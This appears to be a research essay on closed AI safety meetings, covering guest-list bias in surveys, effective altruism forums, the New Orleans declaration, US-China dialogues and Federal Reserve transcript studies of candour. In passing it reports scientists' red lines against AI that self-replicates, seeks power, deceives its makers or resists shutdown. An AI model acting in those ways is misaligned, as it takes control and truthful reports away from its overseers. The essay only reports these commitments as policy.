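| 0.05 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

Once the correlation between guests' opinions (*r*) reaches 0.1, inviting more guests barely helps, because the group can never provide more than 1/*r*, or ten, independent opinions. A few guests who had read different things would add more than another hundred who had read the same memos.

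The correlation also makes the results less precise. The guests' estimates of the probability of catastrophe had a mean of 34% and a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The standard error of the mean would be about three points if their errors were independent, but about eight if their answers were worth only nine independent opinions.

The organiser's remark that leaders hold a wide range of views does not resolve this problem. If a persuasive memo raised every guest's estimate by ten points, the estimates would be just as far apart as before. A spread from 5% to 95% shows that the guests did not simply copy one another, but it does not rule out a shared error. However, shared reading is harmful only to the extent that the reading is wrong. A memo containing a sound argument that guests had overlooked would make their answers both more alike and more accurate.

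The guests answered the survey before the summit, so their answers cannot show whether talking to one another there made their views more extreme, as experiments on like-minded groups suggest it would.

### What other samples say

Other groups have given very different answers. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues estimated when AI would be able to do every task or occupation. One commenter noted that the middle half of the researchers' median dates ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120, compared with 2031 to 2036 at the summit.

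Part of that gap comes from the wording of the question, because doing all jobs is harder than doing 90% of them. The researchers also answered more than two years earlier, before much of the recent progress in AI. Another commenter thought the change in wording explained most of the difference, while the first commenter thought it came mainly from asking different people. The two surveys differ in too many ways to tell which mattered more.

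Estimates of risk vary even more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, specialists and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%. None of the 59 guests at the summit answered below 5%. The summit's question also included disempowerment, so its estimates should be higher, but that can hardly explain why no guest thought the danger remote. Some guests at the Senate's "doomsday" forum had put the chance of catastrophe at zero.

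The commenter titotal explained how the field filters people. Those who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to work on AI safety, so few of them become leaders in it. Those who worry about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The filter therefore affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive as well as estimates of risk. Any specialist field attracts people who think its subject is important. But many people enter AI safety because they already believe a particular forecast, whereas a geologist can study volcanoes without expecting a particular eruption.

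Sceptics can be a biased sample too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that even experts often meet research on catastrophic risk with scepticism. But an expert in building AI has not necessarily studied how it might cause a catastrophe. Neither a survey of AI researchers in general nor a survey of safety leaders obviously gives the right average, because the first includes many people who have given the question little thought and the second leaves out most of those who thought about it and were not convinced.

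Agreement from a differently chosen group is therefore stronger evidence than agreement from more members of the same network. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. So short timelines are not peculiar to the summit's guests. Over half of the respondents also put the risk of losing control of AI, with a possible catastrophe, at or above the level they considered acceptable. That doesn't support the particular figure of 25%, because someone who would accept a risk of only one in a thousand could put the risk far below 25% and still belong to this majority.

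Earlier surveys of AI safety researchers met the same objection. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI* thought its sample had too many technical researchers, who in the commenter's view are more optimistic about technical solutions. The summit's guests leaned the other way, towards policy and advocacy. The same commenter said that deciding who counts as an expert takes many subjective judgements, so two surveys of the field's experts can have samples that lean in opposite directions. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, another survey from within the network, found its estimates notably higher than those published by the existential risk researchers Joseph Carlsmith and Toby Ord. The questions were not identical, though, since Carlsmith's estimate went only to 2070 and Ord's covered the next hundred years.

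### The Leaders Forum of 2019

The Centre for Effective Altruism had been through a very similar argument seven years before. Its Leaders Forum was an invitation-only meeting for people who influenced the direction of the effective altruism movement's work on global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI. In 2019 the Centre sent a survey on the movement's priorities to 56 people, and 33 answered. Six of them worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and four for the Future of Humanity Institute.

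One reader worked out that about half of the respondents were based in London and 30% around San Francisco, and that groups working on global poverty were largely missing. The reader feared that people would mistake the answers for the movement's opinion, for instance on how much money should go to AI. When the organisers asked about the community's problems, the respondents themselves most often wanted it to be more inclusive and welcoming.

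Readers wanted to know which organisations had sent people. The centre named the employers of most respondents, but refused to answer questions about specific organisations not on the list. A staff member said that one organisation had asked for privacy, and that answering for all the others would have identified it. Some groups worked almost entirely outside the effective altruism movement, where it had a mixed reputation.

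The critic who had asked thought this was a bad reason to give up so much transparency, since nearly all the organisations already worked openly within the movement. The critic argued that a secret meeting should stay secret, but that if the centre announced a meeting, it should disclose everything. A MIRI employee who had not attended replied that this all-or-nothing rule would lead organisers to share less of what they had learned.

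Max Dalton, the centre's executive director, conceded much of the criticism. A colleague had drawn up a long list with suggestions from outside advisers, three members of staff voted on each name, and the colleague made the final decision. Dalton expected that their own networks had biased the result. He said it would be fair to regard the guests as "some people who CEA staff think it would be useful to get together", and that calling the event a leaders' forum was probably a mistake. He admitted that the centre had a history of promoting longtermism in "somewhat underhand ways".

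He suggested that a better method in future would be for the centre to pay an independent contractor to find and survey everyone who had spent more than two years working full time on how to choose between causes. The sample would then no longer depend on the guest list. It would still favour people with the funding to think about such questions for two years, but outsiders could check the selection rule and argue about it.

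### The Meta Coordination Forums of 2023 and 2024

By 2023 the centre had dropped "leaders" from the event's name. Thomson, Dalton and Justen (2023), in *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023*, described an event for people who build and fund the movement. They warned that the invitees were not a canonical list of leaders and that an invitation did not prove anyone trustworthy. They also admitted that it might suit them to play down the event's importance to attract less scrutiny.

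The organisers had reason to be careful, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022 and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. They now published the names of 31 of the 43 people who planned to attend. The other 12 preferred not to be listed.

Guy Raveh objected that it was wrong for anyone to "direct these important decisions from the shadows". He said the scandals had shown that members could not know whether the hidden guests deserved their trust. Stephen Clare thought the benefits of transparency were real but fairly small, and that some guests might have strong personal reasons for privacy. Vaidehi Agarwalla gave a likely reason, which was that after FTX a public link to the movement could make it harder for people to work with outsiders. Raveh answered that such people could stay away.

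Other readers asked who was missing. James Özden could find only one guest who worked mainly on animals, and people who organised regional groups could find no one currently doing that job. Rockwell, who helped run one such group, suggested that the groups elect a representative. Dalton replied that the meeting's organisers had invited some people who ran local and university groups, but might not have got the balance right. Readers could discuss this because they knew most of the guests' names, whereas the critics of the 2026 summit did not.

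The organisers also surveyed the guests before the 2023 forum, and 41 of the 45 people they asked replied. In their summary, they told readers to treat the results as the average opinion of the people who had accepted an invitation, not as the view of the movement or its leaders. The same centre had therefore already written the warning that Jan wanted in 2026.

One of the answers also bears on the calculation about shared sources. Guests rated how far their organisations deferred to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities, and the average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). This shows that people who run separate organisations may not reach their conclusions independently, particularly when they depend on the same funder. It does not give a value for *r*, however, and these guests were not the ones who came to the 2026 summit.

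The argument resumed in 2024. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) named 31 guests, and *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (Solar, 2024) later put the attendance at 39. Raveh repeated that nobody should be able to keep their name off the list. Neel Nanda thought a ban on unnamed guests would be silly. He argued that some useful people would stay away but keep their influence anyway, because they exercise most of it outside such meetings. Raveh replied that people should help to steer the movement only if they accept scrutiny.

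Nanda also asked which scandals a list of names would have prevented. Another commenter agreed that it would not have helped in most cases, but imagined one in which the movement had been promoting some lifestyle and the biggest manufacturer of the products involved turned out to have been a guest at its core events. The published list did prompt a similar question. A reader noticed the name of Kelsey Piper, a journalist, and wondered whether a reporter should keep more distance from the people making the decisions, which nobody could have asked about her if she had stayed off the list.

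Nanda is probably right that a compulsory list would deter some guests. But the organisers could publish the number of guests from each school of thought, or the number whose employers share a funder, without naming anybody. That would let readers judge the selection effect, though it would not satisfy Raveh, who wants to hold particular people responsible.

### Whether people inside the network can disagree

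A diverse guest list would be of little use if guests were afraid to say what they thought. Soon after FTX collapsed, about ten members of the movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, published a critique of more than 20,000 words called *Doing EA Better*. They remained anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding.

They argued that people in the movement who praise somebody as "value-aligned" usually mean that the person accepts a package of views, including longtermism, utilitarianism and a particular approach to existential risk, and not only that the person wants to do good. Employers and grant-makers who look for value alignment therefore end up choosing people who agree with them. According to the critique, the movement welcomes technical corrections but resists criticism of its basic assumptions or leading figures. And because a few connected funders pay for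 most of the work, people with such criticisms tend to keep quiet.

If this is true, a survey has a problem that changing the guest list cannot fix, because the dissenters have left the field or learned to hide their views. The evidence is hard to check because much of it is personal experience from anonymous sources. The critique also exaggerates when it describes the movement as uniform along essentially all dimensions, since its ten authors disagreed with one another about some of their own points.

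Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and has evaluated grants for the movement, said he had seen funders do basically nothing he would call punishing dissent, and many of his own notes on applicants complained that they were too conformist. But he also said that evaluators struggle with ideas expressed in unfamiliar vocabulary, and that some cringe at proposals that sound odd within the movement. A funder may therefore sincerely welcome disagreement and still turn down most of the people who disagree. Habryka, who had attended earlier versions of the forum, also thought that invitations depended largely on whom the centre's staff knew well enough to feel comfortable inviting.

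Academics outside the movement have described a similar pattern. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study in the journal First Monday of AI safety's "epistemic culture", the shared habits by which a group decides what it knows. They looked at online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and argued that the community recruits people and produces knowledge through practices that reinforce each other. For example, a student might find the field through a forum, take career advice from one of its charities, enter one of its competitions and then publish research that the next student reads on the forum. On this account the summit's guests had far more in common than the memos they had read, and their opinions would not have been independent even without the memos. The argument explains how a belief could spread without good evidence, but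 it cannot show that the belief is false, because sound ideas spread through the same channels.

*aog's Shortform*, a series of short posts, defends tight networks. It argues that small intellectual scenes make new ideas more likely, because their members share a framework in which an unusual idea makes sense. It describes two influential scenes in AI risk, one around MIRI and Pause AI that wants to pause or stop AI development, and one around Constellation and Anthropic that works on practical safety techniques. If each had needed the other's approval before starting work, both might have achieved less. This is a good reason to hold a summit for people who already agree on a great deal, but it gives the organisers no reason to expect that the people they left out would agree as well.

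## The case for small private meetings

A meeting can be worth holding even if it represents nobody. Defenders of private meetings mostly argue that privacy lets the guests say or do something that publicity would prevent. They give at least six separate reasons, which are often grouped under the word "candour" but support different kinds of closure.

### Speaking without a name attached

An employee who thinks an AI company's safety tests are poor may lose their job by saying so in public. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, who had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic, had already quit Anthropic over safety fears when he agreed to speak at a public event that September. Under the Chatham House Rule, an employee with the same fears could raise them while still at the company, when they know more and may be able to change something there.

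The Rule keeps a speaker's name from the public, but the other guests still hear everything. In Puerto Rico, a Google researcher who wanted to contradict the company might have had to do it in front of its general counsel. Anonymous warnings are also hard to act on. If guests may repeat only that some AI company has cut its tests short, a regulator would not know which company to inspect.

Fathom, an American non-profit, ran its own meetings under the Chatham House Rule. As a compromise, *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), Fathom's report on them, includes quotations that participants explicitly agreed to share. Speakers will probably approve their safest remarks, but these are still more useful to outsiders than the host's summary.

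People may also change their minds more easily if nobody has reported what they said first. James Madison made this argument in 1830 about the closed convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. He said that the delegates' opinions had kept shifting, and that they would have felt obliged to stay consistent if they had committed themselves publicly at the start. He thought a public convention would never have agreed on a constitution.

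A researcher who has mocked the idea of dangerous AI and is starting to take it seriously could also find it easier to change position in private. But people also give way in private for worse reasons, such as the hope of a grant from the host, and outsiders cannot tell which reason it was. After Madison's convention, the states debated the finished text in conventions of their own before it took effect, a safeguard that meetings about AI mostly lack.

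Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that fear sells, and that articles quoting people out of context had made the argument over AI safety look fiercer than it was. Researchers who knew each other's views only from the newspapers thought they disagreed more than they did. He recalled that the audience at a meeting in Puerto Rico laughed when Stuart Russell mentioned the belief that only luddites who knew little about AI worried about its safety. A researcher who expected the press to print their name beside a picture of an armed robot had a reason to avoid any meeting with reporters in it.

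Avoiding misleading coverage was a better reason to exclude reporters in 2015 than it is now. The Future of Life Institute has since become a campaigning organisation that seeks press attention. Excluding reporters also does not guarantee sober coverage, as the headline about a "secret meeting" in New Orleans shows. An organiser who fears misleading reports during a discussion could admit journalists on condition that they publish nothing until it ends. Journalists attended the 1975 Asilomar conference, and the biologists there still reached an agreement.

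### Size, dangerous information and rivals

A group has to be fairly small to hold a conversation. If 12 people talk for two hours, each gets ten minutes, but if 90 people do, each gets 80 seconds. Matt Clifford gave a version of this reason for limiting Bletchley to about 100 places. It is a good reason for a limit, but it does not help the organiser decide whom to invite, and a small discussion can still be broadcast. Even 90 or 100 people are too many for one conversation, so organisers divide them into groups, and they could divide 300 people in the same way.

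Some information is dangerous to publish. A tester may need to explain how a model gave usable advice on making a pathogen, or describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Few people would want that discussion in public. But officials can extend the secrecy from the dangerous details to the rules. In August 2026 the White House refused to publish a framework for evaluating AI models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy, and that critics warned the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI, so that the oversight could be "seen and questioned". A government can keep a dangerous test question secret and still publish the standard a model must meet.

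The sixth reason is that privacy lets rivals find out whether they can agree before they have to justify meeting. If a union leader openly meets a right-wing broadcaster, union members may demand an explanation before the two have agreed on anything. Companies may need the same protection. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

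The objection is that the people these leaders represent cannot influence a deal they do not know about, and outsiders cannot press the two sides to finish it. Customers and regulators might have wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead with the tests, but they could hardly ask for an agreement they had not heard of.

Each of the six reasons justifies some of an organiser's choices and not others.

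| Reason | What it can justify | What it cannot justify |
|---|---|---|
| Employees may depart from their employer's line | Withholding speakers' names and employers | Hiding the arguments they made |
| People may change their minds | Making no recording, or releasing it late | Withholding the draft from outside comment |
| Press coverage may deter guests | Keeping reporters out, or delaying their reports | Saying nothing afterwards |
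| Small groups converse better | Limiting numbers | Filling every place by private invitation |
| Some information is dangerous | Withholding that information | Withholding the rules that rest on it |
| Rivals need to meet unseen | Hiding the guest list for a time | Hiding it after they have signed a text together |

Only the last of the six reasons supports a secret guest list, and only until the guests are ready to appear together. Fear of being quoted does not, because a published list reveals who came but not what anyone said. In a very small meeting, a list can help readers guess who made a remark, but that is much harder with 90 guests. None of the six reasons justifies having the host write the final text, since a host can protect every speaker and still let the guests choose the subjects and draft the document.

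### The rivals in New Orleans

The New Orleans meeting of January 2026 is the best recent example of rivals meeting in private. It brought together in a hotel union representatives, church leaders, conservative academics, progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president, and commentators from Donald Trump's movement. Participants told Nguyen that Tegmark had invited them. Her report gives earlier dates for the meeting, but the event's website supports the declaration's dates of 26 to 28 January.

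One guest was Joe Allen, a former correspondent for *War Room*, the programme hosted by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Allen was surprised by how quickly people agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and that the law should not treat AI as a person. At least 94% of attendees approved each principle in the declaration.

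The alliance soon became public. The Future of Life Institute published the declaration on 4 March, and in September it held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The press named speakers in advance, several hundred people came, and Reuters filmed part of it. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that Sanders and Bannon both called there for stronger oversight of AI. Secret meetings between rivals are supposed to work this way, by helping them find some agreement that they then defend in public.

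It is less clear that they needed the secrecy. Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, had all signed the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the best-known opponents had already appeared together on a public list. Privacy may have mattered more to organisations whose members would have objected to the other participants. Nobody held a similar meeting with an open guest list, so there is nothing to compare this one with.

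The guest list is no longer entirely private either. Nguyen reported in March that it was, but the Future of Life Institute's website for the event now has biographies of about 100 people, including some from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and groups founded by parents. By a rough count, 12 of the 100 worked for the institute and about 20 more for other organisations concerned mainly with AI safety, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US.

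The biographies do not prove attendance, but if these people did attend, about a third of the participants came from the existing safety movement. The other two-thirds were unusually varied for a meeting about AI, so the organisers' claim to have built a broad coalition has some basis. The 94% figure is harder to interpret because Nguyen does not say whether the institute's own staff voted.

### Who wrote the declaration

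NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026) reported that a coalition convened by the Future of Life Institute drafted the declaration, and that the institute "facilitated the drafting process". The coalition included the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union, worked on the draft but could not come to New Orleans. Allen had been to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. NBC also disclosed that the institute had funded the centre that paid for its reporter's fellowship.

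Most of the writing therefore seems to have happened before most of the guests arrived. That would explain why Allen found the agreement in New Orleans so quick, yet told NBC News that the declaration was the product of "painstaking consensus" among people who had thought about AI's dangers for years.

The guests sound more like authors in Richardson's account, *Keep the Future Human*, a post for the G20 Interfaith Forum. Richardson writes that the institute's Anthony Aguirre opened the meeting by asking the participants to identify principles, with the aim of producing a declaration by the end. The sessions covered wealth and power, human dignity, and freedom and privacy, and then somebody introduced the "final proclamation". The two accounts can both be true if the guests discussed the subjects freely while a draft already existed. Richardson's post also shows what the Chatham House Rule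 allows, since it reports the arguments at length but attributes them to "participants" or "the group" and names only Aguirre.

None of these accounts explains how a guest could propose an amendment or who decided whether to accept it, but the documents give some clues.

The first is the preamble, which the Future of Life Institute wrote. In the version dated January, the institute put its own name under the preamble, and the signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles that followed. The current web version prints the preamble without the institute's name, so a reader could easily think the coalition was describing itself in the line "a remarkably broad coalition rejects this path", when the institute wrote that line about the coalition it had hosted.

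The demand about superintelligence also came from the host. The declaration repeats the conditional ban from the institute's 2025 statement almost word for word.

The unions did less well. Richardson reports that the discussion covered strengthening unions and reviving manufacturing, but the declaration mentions neither. On the day of its release, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to America's largest union federation, published a supplementary statement that supported "the spirit" of the principles but added demands, including stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining. The statement also rejected the idea that people must accept AI as inevitable.

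The event website has a text marked "Draft Preamble by FLI". Its preamble and principles are the same as the published ones, except that seven of the principles appear twice. If the guests received this version, they changed almost nothing. But the institute may have updated the website after the meeting, so the text is weak evidence of how much the guests changed.

The documents suggest that the host had more influence over the text than the guests did. What happened to the unions has an innocent explanation, though. Conservatives may have refused to endorse collective bargaining, and a coalition has to leave out whatever its members dispute. The supplementary statement was a good solution because it let an organisation join the coalition and state its reservations in the same place. The Asilomar list of 2017 had not allowed this.

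### A closed door against the industry

The organisers deliberately left out the large AI developers. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests had eventually dominated other conferences because of "their size and weight and funding capabilities". The biographies do include the heads of two small AI firms, Conjecture and Servitium AI.

Closing a meeting gives power to whoever sends the invitations, whatever their interests. Critics of the Senate forums saw closed meetings as a privilege for technology companies, but the companies' opponents used one to organise in New Orleans. Sanders, who attacks the industry's billionaires, also convened a private briefing for senators in September 2026. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) listed the speakers as Tegmark, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton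 and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who were to have an hour with senators from both parties.

That answers the claim that closed meetings inevitably serve the industry, but not the other objections. The Future of Life Institute chose the guests, framed the discussion and wrote the preamble. The institute is also well funded, and Hardin announced that it would spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. A church that signed because of the principles on children has also endorsed a ban on superintelligence, which it may care about much less.

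The church could have refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's declaration, which binds nobody, but the declaration's supporters want it to lead to laws. The campaign group Ekō runs a public petition for it and says the signatures will give lawmakers "a political mandate". People who sign a finished text can show their support, but they have no part in deciding what it covers.

Javorsky acknowledged that civil society groups in a room together may think they are representative, and said that the organisers had to check with "real people". The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. Given two options, 80% chose keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Some 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

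Respondents had to choose between opposing statements selected by the poll's sponsor, which probably raised the figures, though a gap of 80 to 10 is too wide for the wording alone to explain. The timing is a bigger weakness, because the poll came three weeks after the New Orleans meeting, so voters could approve the guests' priorities but could not add their own.

More than 900 individuals and 313 organisations have now signed the principles. One signatory is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead AI work at Microsoft, so at least one industry leader endorsed them even though the companies did not help draft them. A less flattering explanation is that many of the principles are so general that he could sign them without changing much.

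### Private talks between Americans and Chinese

Rival governments have an even stronger reason to begin in private. If an official mentions a possible concession, the other side may treat it as an offer. Academics and former officials can discuss the same idea without committing anyone. This is the purpose of a Track II dialogue, in which experts from rival states hold unofficial talks.

The best-known talks of this kind on AI safety are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China and the West. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Each meeting ended with a public statement, and the signatories are public too. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records that Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese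 computer scientist, signed the first three statements and that Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice.

Participants at the Beijing meeting agreed on "red lines" that developers should not cross, such as creating AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, or deceive its makers. In Venice the scientists called AI safety a "global public good". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* set out how governments might act on these ideas. Developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines, experts and safety authorities would set up incident reporting and contingency plans, and an international body would coordinate the work. In Shanghai participants discussed the risk that AI systems would pursue goals their makers did not intend.

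This arrangement is easier to defend than a secret guest list. The scientists can explore ideas in private, but anyone who agrees to a conclusion has to sign it publicly, and outsiders can dispute the text. The main objection is that the scientists have no power to carry out what they agree. A Chinese computer scientist and a Canadian one may agree on a red line that neither the Chinese nor the US government intends to observe. Scientists who accept an invitation to discuss extreme risks are also likely to take those risks seriously already, so their agreement across a political divide is weak evidence of what colleagues in either country who dismiss those risks would accept.

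Other Track II talks deal with security and have lasted longer. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman drew on seven years in a dialogue about AI and national security to discuss why such talks should continue while the two countries compete. They pointed to a shared fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI. Over seven years, people can learn which of their counterparts' claims to believe, and they have little chance to do that at a large public summit.

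Keeping the press out does not remove mistrust between the participants, however. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials defended the governments' own safety talks partly because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That defence is public, so China's officials can read it too. If each side joins the talks to find the other's weaknesses, both have a reason to say little, even without reporters present.

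The official talks between the US and China did move forward in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, and in September, around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, they agreed to continue. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) described each government as seeing the other as the problem, so even a modest proposal was an achievement.

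Supporters of the private dialogues can point out that the notification system resembles the incident reporting in the Noema article, but the idea was not unique to the dialogues. Tanner and colleagues list incident sharing among the subjects that leaders discussed at the G7 summit in June, and alarming cyberattacks carried out with AI had given both governments their own reason to want a warning system. The September proposal was also much weaker than the Beijing red lines. It would require governments to report incidents but would not stop anyone from building the systems that caused them.

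The influence of the red lines is clearer in the New Orleans declaration, which says that AI systems must not be able to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists in the International Dialogues, signed the declaration. So the ideas have spread from one private meeting to another, partly through the same people, but it is much harder to show that these ideas have changed what either government does. The best evidence would come from officials saying which private conversations had influenced them, but they have little reason to do so because Track II talks are confidential.

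## Whether privacy makes people more candid and groups wiser

Defenders of private AI meetings predict that people will say more when outsiders cannot hear them, and usually add that the group will reach better conclusions. These claims need separate evidence, because a committee can decide well or badly whether its members argue frankly or read out prepared speeches. The best evidence comes from outside AI: constitutional conventions, a central bank and experiments with ordinary citizens.

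### What an audience does to an argument

The political theorist Jon Elster compared two assemblies that wrote constitutions. The American convention of 1787 met in secret, which Madison defended, while the French assembly of 1789 debated in front of noisy public galleries. He distinguished arguing, in which people try to persuade each other with reasons, from bargaining, in which they use threats and promises.

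A delegate speaking in public cannot easily justify a rule by saying it would make his own state richer. He has to say that it would benefit the whole country, and may then have to accept other rules that follow from the same principle. Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy, because it works even on insincere speakers. But an audience also rewards showmanship and makes it embarrassing to back down. Elster concluded that secrecy encouraged bargaining, but that when the delegates in Philadelphia, who met in secret, did argue, they argued better than the French, who met in public.

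Simone Chambers's 2004 article *Behind Closed Doors* explained this mixed result by separating two things people want from a discussion. They want speakers to explain their reasons and defend them under questioning, which often goes better in private. They also want reasons that everyone affected could accept, which requires speakers to keep the wider public in mind. For example, an AI company's lawyer might explain frankly at a private meeting what a testing rule would cost, and engineers could challenge the figures. But if all the guests work in the industry, nobody has to explain why the public should bear the risk of having no rule. In comments quoted by IVN, Chambers said that people who deliberate behind closed doors must be ready to justify doing so.

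On this theory, the case for privacy depends on what a meeting is for. When unions and conservatives look for a compromise, as in New Orleans, they are partly bargaining, so privacy should help them. People writing principles on behalf of humanity, as at Asilomar in 2017, need to give the kind of reasons that an audience encourages.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

Researchers who want to compare secret and public discussion rarely have a record of what was said in secret. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, created such a record by accident. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets the country's main interest rate. Seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks take part in the discussion, but only 12 of these 19 people vote at any one time.

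From the 1970s, staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had typed up the discussions and kept the transcripts. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

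Researchers can therefore read what members said when they expected permanent secrecy and what many of the same people said once they expected publication. Members had not asked for the change to improve their discussions, and it surprised most of them. This makes it a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition as a researcher would in a laboratory. The experiment is imperfect because the economy and some of the members changed too, and a few members had learned of the transcripts earlier in 1993.

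Greenspan had opposed publication. He told Congress that the committee could not work well if members had to worry that their "half-thought-through" ideas would soon become public, and that the record would become a "sterile set of bland pronouncements".

### Less open disagreement

Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested his prediction in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. They studied meetings from 1989 to 1997, at which Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the other members gave their opinions before a formal vote. Members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposal after 1993, even when the researchers accounted for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. Meade and Stasavage suggested that publication may have let Greenspan's views dominate.

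Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give the raw counts from the same data. From 1989 to 1992, voting members disagreed aloud 48 times out of 325, or 15%. From 1994 to 1997 they did so 27 times out of 320, or 8%. (An early paper by Meade put the rate for the whole period much higher, at 28%, but Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, carries a correction to 11.8%, which fits these counts.)

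In the same counts, dissenting votes fell even more steeply, from 35 to 13, although the Fed had published votes all along. Publishing the transcripts cannot easily explain that fall, so something else was probably making members more agreeable. Meade and Stasavage report that the change in votes disappears in their statistical model while the change in speech remains. Their conclusion therefore depends on how well the model adjusts for other causes. A quieter economy is unlikely to be one of those causes, because Swank and colleagues found that interest-rate decisions were, if anything, more complicated after 1993.

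Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, offer other explanations. New members were more moderate, and Greenspan may have worked harder to get agreement. They searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for words and phrases that people use when they reason. The share of sentences containing them rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but the rise had begun when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. Once they allowed for the chairman and other influences, they found that publication made no significant difference. A weakness of their method is that a member who reads out a well-argued script scores as highly as one who answers a colleague.

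### More preparation and fewer questions

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked for both a benefit and a cost of making deliberations public. Members who know that outsiders will eventually read their words have a reason to prepare, which the researchers call discipline, and a reason to avoid being wrong alone, which they call conformity.

They used the fact that each meeting has two main discussions. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, using information gathered over the previous weeks. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal, largely without a script. Discipline should appear mostly in the first and conformity in the second.

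On average, members spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion after 1993 but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They seem to have debated less and given speeches instead. But the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions, and other things were changing at the same time.

Hansen and his colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newcomers have more to prove, so publication should affect them more, whereas a recession or a change in editing should affect everyone. They followed the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after. They counted words and numbers, and used software that sorts vocabulary into topics to compare what people talked about. The table shows how newcomers' behaviour changed compared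 with that of members who had 20 more years at the Fed. Percentages are relative to the committee's average before the change.

| Newcomers compared with veterans | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | Up 48% | Up 78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | Down 34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | Down 52% |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |

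When the researchers repeated the test as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these differences, so newcomers' behaviour was not already shifting in this direction.

The evidence that newcomers suppressed disagreement is weaker. Their estimated probability of not dissenting rose by only 3.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's record of who disagreed. The fall in questions is more worrying for anyone who values candour, because asking a question doesn't commit the speaker to a position and should be easier than dissenting.

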